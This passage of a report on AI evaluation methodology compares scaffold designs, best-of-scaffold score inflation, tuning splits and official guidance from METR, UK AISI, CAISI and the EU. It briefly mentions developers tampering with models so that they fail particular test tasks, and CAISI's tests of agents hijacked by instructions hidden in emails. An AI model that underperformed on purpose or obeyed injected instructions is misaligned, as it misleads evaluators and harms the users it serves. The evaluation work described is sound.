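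Even a very high ratio wouldn't show that rankings are unreliable, because the variance between scaffolds includes the main effect, which cancels when all models use the same scaffold. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiment, this main effect makes up about 88% of the total variance, because the fuller scaffolds helped all three models. Differences between the models account for 3%, and the interaction between model and scaffold, together with luck, accounts for the remaining 9%.

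## Choosing a protocol for comparing rival models

Running every model in the same scaffold cancels the scaffold main effect but leaves the interaction in place. A tester can accept the interaction, let the developers' own software determine it, try to tune it away, or measure it. These choices lead to four designs:

| Design | What it measures | Models it may favour | Work for six models |
|---|---|---|---|
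| One minimal common scaffold | Models under identical conditions | Models that have practised with a bare command line | 6 test runs |
| Each developer's own scaffold | Finished products | Models whose developers have put the most work into their software | 6 test runs, with up to 6 scaffolds to install and check |
| Equal tuning for each model, best result reported | What each model can do with a stated amount of help | Models that respond quickly to tuning, or that the tester already knows well | 6 test runs, plus about 6 working days of tuning |
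| Several scaffolds for all models, spread reported | How much the results depend on the scaffold | Models that suit most of the chosen scaffolds | 18 test runs with three scaffolds |

The six days of tuning are based on an assumed one day per model, roughly the time METR spent on each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models in one of its evaluations. Testers can also combine designs, for example by using one scaffold for every model and a second for those with close scores.

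### The case for a minimal common scaffold

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. SWE-bench's developers use this scaffold for their "Bash Only" leaderboard, where every model has a command line and the same system prompt. Willison considers the shared prompt important for a fair comparison, though it means the leaderboard doesn't measure the quality of different scaffolds or optimised prompts. CAIS also chose Terminus-2 over the model developers' own scaffolds to make its comparison fair.

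Other people can repeat such a test. CAIS published its version of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, contributed its bug fixes to the software that runs them, and stated that each task had 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. But Claude Code and Codex change often, so a tester who repeats a run a few months later may unknowingly use a different scaffold.

A tester who chooses a scaffold before a new model comes out can't keep adjusting it to raise that model's score, which is Epoch AI's worry about hill-climbing. Because the developer doesn't supply the scaffold, a company with a large engineering team can't raise its score by building a better one. On the February 2026 leaderboard, MiniMax M2.5 scored 75.8%, level with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and one point behind Claude Opus 4.5. If each model had run in its own developer's scaffold, the scores would also have reflected how much each company had spent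 on building it.

Developers still have some influence. They can train their models in a public scaffold, as Poolside and KAT-Coder's developers did with mini-SWE-agent. They also control access, because testers can't run a model in their own scaffold if it is available only inside its developer's product. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best coding model at the time, was missing from the February leaderboard. Willison suggests this may be because OpenAI had not yet offered it through its API.

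"Minimal" is also relative. Willison puts mini-SWE-agent at about 9,000 lines of Python, and its prompts are design decisions like any others.

CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, which is an easy way to check whether its own scaffold put some models at a disadvantage. It did not run Claude in Claude Code, so its check for Claude relies only on Anthropic's published scores.

### Why it can understate what a misuser could do

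Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to use the tester's scaffold. METR's guidelines for elicitation note that a person who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can train it further. Even when further training is impossible, a widely available model will have many users trying different approaches, and a tester can't easily predict what they might achieve with clever prompts and tools. METR also wants to guard against a developer altering a model so that it fails the particular tasks in a test, and active elicitation makes such tampering harder.

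*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for tests in which a team stands in for the misuser and tries to get the most dangerous performance it can from a model. The result is meant as an upper limit on what an outsider could achieve, while a score from a single plain scaffold is closer to a lower limit.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But UK AISI did no elicitation specific to these open models, and acknowledges that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do. If so, defenders have less time than the published gap suggests before criminals can download a model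 as capable as today's best.

The same tests show how an attacker's constraints can differ from a tester's. At list prices, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse on average, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed 76% of the time.

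### Reporting the best of several scaffolds

Trying each model in several scaffolds and reporting its best score introduces a new error, because the best score is partly due to luck.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% in each of three scaffolds, and chance shifts each measured score by a typical 3 points, which is about what one attempt at each of 270 tasks would produce. The tester might measure 58%, 61% and 63%, and report 63%. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected result is:

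average best score = true score + k × typical error

Here k depends only on the number of scaffolds and is 0.85 for three, so the best score averages 62.5%. The inflation grows as the tester tries more scaffolds:

| Equally good scaffolds tried | k | Average inflation with errors of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |

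If a tester tries model A in three scaffolds and an equally good model B in one, A's best score will beat B's score three times out of four. A can easily get more tries than B when it has its own developer's scaffold as well as the common ones.

Trying the same number of scaffolds for each model doesn't fully solve the problem, because it favors models that perform about equally well in all of them. If one scaffold suits A far better than the others do, it will almost always produce A's best score, which will hardly be inflated. If B does equally well in all three, its best score will still be 2.5 points too high on average.

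The inflation is smaller when the scaffolds run on the same tasks, as they should. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all three scores together without changing which is highest. If three-quarters of the error variance is shared, the inflation halves to about 1.3 points, which is still more than the gap between many leading models.

### Tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another

METR's remedy is to separate development tasks from test tasks. For *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), for example, it worked on the scaffold with one suite and tested on a different suite of 76 tasks.

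The drawback is that the tester sometimes picks the wrong scaffold. If one of two scaffolds is truly 3 points better and each development score has an independent error of 3 points, the tester will choose the worse one about 24% of the time. This lowers the final score by 0.7 points on average.

METR's guidelines also set out how to treat failures, which they divide into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester does |
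|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model submits without checking its answer despite having plenty of budget left | Fix it, even during the final test |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development set, then let later failures stand |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it in either way, but decide which before the final test |

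The tester works through the development set until no spurious failures remain and they have worked on all the main causes of failure, or at least the five biggest. If a spurious failure occurs during the final test, the tester can fix it and rerun the task, continue from the point where it went wrong, or count the run as a success.

This last step can bias a comparison of rival models, because a tester who reads model A's failed runs more closely than model B's will find more spurious failures to forgive in A. METR asks for a written explanation of every failed run so that a third party can check the decisions. It also suggests running the whole procedure on a well-known reference model to check that the score looks reasonable. METR describes its guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not yet used them for a full evaluation when it wrote them.

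Equal tuning is also hard to define. Equal hours are easy to check, but tuning may take an hour for a model that suits the tester's starting scaffold and a week for another. METR's stopping rule would allow each model as long as it needs, which is closer to equal opportunity.

In practice, testers often achieve neither. METR spent a day on each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and warned that other scaffolds might get much more out of them. It gave DeepSeek-R1 and R1-0528 budgets of 8 million tokens and the other models 2 million. METR expected only Qwen2.5-72B to gain substantially from a larger budget, but that model's API was too unreliable to try it.

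### What official guidance asks for

In its elicitation checklist, UK AISI asks its own researchers to set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. It also asks them to fix glaring failures, try every prompting technique that might help, and report unsuccessful experiments as well as successful ones. The Institute finds that elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model to another, which counts against tuning a scaffold on one company's model and then using it to test other companies' models.

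The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, addresses comparisons more directly in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper separates how models produce answers from how testers grade them. Grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same only if the purpose of the test requires it, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one.

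The document doesn't cover agent tests, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to METR and to American guidance for scaffold design. It therefore supports the principle that the degree of standardisation should depend on the test's purpose, but doesn't address whether to choose Terminus-2 or Claude Code.

The International Network also recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. This protects against selection bias, but it would leave only 100 to 150 tasks for scoring in a 500-task benchmark. At a success rate of 75%, the margin of error would be 7 to 8 points either way, compared with about 4 for the full set. A tester who followed these proportions could seldom tell two leading models apart. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that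 a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

The European Union's rules are for assessing how dangerous a model is, not for ranking rival models. The European Commission describes the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what the chapter's Appendix 3.2 requires of companies that sign. They must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, keep under-elicitation to a minimum, and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way they expect people to use the model. They can do this with scaffolds, tools, prompts, further training and larger computing budgets.

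Because a developer can meet this standard with a scaffold that no rival uses, two companies could both comply and still publish scores that should not be compared with each other.

American guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and unrelated to the nonprofit CAIS. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. CAISI wrote the voluntary practices mainly for technical staff who run tests, but hopes they will also inform decisions about which AI systems to buy. The International Network drew on the draft for three principles of protocol design: comparability between models, similarity to real use, and cost control. The first two often conflict because people may use different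 scaffolds with different models.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urged CAISI to consider readers without technical training, because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on test results. These readers are unlikely to notice a footnote about a scaffold.

### How CAISI compares Chinese and American models

CAISI published its first comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, it ran all agent tests in Inspect's built-in ReAct scaffold and kept the scaffold and budgets the same for every model "to ensure comparability" (CAISI, 2026).

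The budget was 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and 1 million for two other agent tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which used the same budgets, gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct tokens, but the scaffold resends so much of the history that total input reaches 20 million. Under CAISI's weights, the agent has used 100,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 592,000 tokens. CAISI would have stopped this run on SWE-bench Verified, but not on the other two tests. Because of the weights, CAISI's limit of 1 million isn't directly comparable to UK AISI's limit of 2.5 million, which counts every token in full.

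CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including keeping the model's earlier reasoning, rather than making everything identical across models. It then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. These steps avoid many of the hosting problems that Epoch AI found, but a score on a science quiz can't show whether the model works well in an agent scaffold.

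These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (agent test) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (agent test, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (agent test) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, but in DeepSeek's own results it was about level with models released two months earlier.

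According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), critics in a popular online thread called the evaluation a "hit piece" and argued that private tests such as PortBench put open models at a disadvantage because their developers can't prepare for the tests. Other commenters thought that the ReAct scaffold and the budgets understated V4 Pro's ability, and that it might do better in a more aggressive scaffold.

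CAISI states that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which is a good reply to the suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly. But committing in advance doesn't answer the objection about the scaffold, because the chosen scaffold may still happen to suit one model poorly. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget.

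The scaffold probably isn't the main reason for the gap. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by only 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, one of CAISI's agent tests, but by 17 on the abstract puzzles, which aren't agent tests. CAISI's combined ratings, which weight five subject areas equally, put Opus 199 points ahead, or about three times the odds of solving a given task. A better scaffold would affect only the agent tests, which fall in two of the five areas, so to close that gap it would have to help V4 Pro enormously there without helping Opus. Still, CAISI could have settled the question more directly by running both models in a second scaffold.

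The assessment of GLM-5.2 two months later shows how much a small difference in setup can matter. For three mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without this prompt. GLM-5.2 used it and beat Claude Opus 4.8 on two of the three tests, by about 1.5 and 2 points. If Opus gained nothing from such a prompt, leaving it out would have put GLM-5.2 behind on all three. CAISI's note on the prompt doesn't specify which models received it, so readers can't tell whether Opus did too.

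In the same report, CAISI used a different design to test how easily attackers can hijack an agent with instructions hidden in emails or documents. It tried 31 public attacks on each model, chose the most effective one on a development set, and then measured its success on separate tests. If all 31 attacks were equally good and each result had an error of 3 points, reporting the best result directly would have inflated it by about 6 points. CAISI explains that choosing the most effective attack simulates a real attacker, who would do the same. An attacker would also choose the best scaffold for hacking, but CAISI's tests of hacking ability did not include a similar selection step.

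CAISI also tested the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. This makes sense for judging danger, but ordinary customers can't buy those versions. A company choosing between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 for security work might find a smaller gap than CAISI did, because GPT-5.5 would refuse some of the work.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model before its public release. The token limit on The Last Ones may have lowered Kimi K3's average, but it can't explain the whole gap between Kimi K3 and the best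 models, because Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

### What a report should disclose

The International Network asks testers to record the model version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the test code and all settings, including those they tried and dropped. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card", a standard form that covers the scaffold's tools, memory, retries, checks on the model's work, permissions, logs and computing environment. Readers could compare two cards to see which differences might explain a gap in scores.

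A comparison of rival models also needs to show how each model's treatment differed:

| Part of the protocol | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Version, prompts and tools, with every difference between models |
| Access | Model version, host, programming interface, and whether safeguards were on |
| Budget | Limit, method of counting, number of attempts, and how many runs hit the limit |
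| Tuning | Hours spent on each model, setups tried, tasks used, and any help from the developer |
| Scoring | Treatment of refusals, cheating, crashes and reruns |
| Uncertainty | Margins of error, and any pairs of models that changed order in another scaffold |

Much of this takes almost no effort to report, since the tester already has the information. But McFadyen and colleagues found that most published sources don't even give a token limit.

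Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a company from choosing the scaffold that makes its model look best. A complete card also can't show how a rival's model would have done in that scaffold. To find out, they recommend running at least two models in at least two scaffolds and reporting how often the models' ranking changes.

METR would also have the testers sign a statement that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then look for one. The statement is weak evidence by itself, but a tester who spent an afternoon on one model and a month on its rival would find it awkward to sign for both.

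### A ranking, a purchase and a danger threshold

For a public ranking, a minimal common scaffold is the best starting point because outsiders can check it and it costs little per model. The tester should then run models with close scores in a second scaffold, and preferably a third, since adding scaffolds improves a ranking's reliability more than adding tasks does once a benchmark is large. If two models change places between scaffolds, or the gap between them is within the margin of error, the ranking should show a tie. If three of six models are close, testing those three in a second scaffold raises the number of test runs from 6 to 9, compared with 12 for testing all six in both scaffolds.

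A customer comparing models for a **purchase** should run each one in its developer's own scaffold, with safeguards on and a budget set in dollars. The customer's own tasks are a better test than a public benchmark. A company that plans to build the model into its own software should use that software as the common scaffold, and can ignore results from developers' scaffolds, such as Claude's in Claude Code.

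To test whether a model crosses a danger threshold, the tester should try several scaffolds, tune them to the model, and score the best one on tasks not used for tuning, with a budget that a plausible attacker could afford. The tester should use the same rule for when to stop tuning every developer's model. Otherwise, the model that gets the most tuning is the most likely to cross the threshold, and its developer would have to pay for extra safeguards.

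The tester should also add a safety margin openly instead of relying on an inflated best score. Suppose the threshold is 55, as in the earlier example, and a well-tuned model scores 52 with a typical error of 3 points. If nothing else is known about the model, the chance that its true score is above the threshold is about 16%. A government that wanted to keep this chance below 2.5% would require the safeguards for any model that scored above 49.
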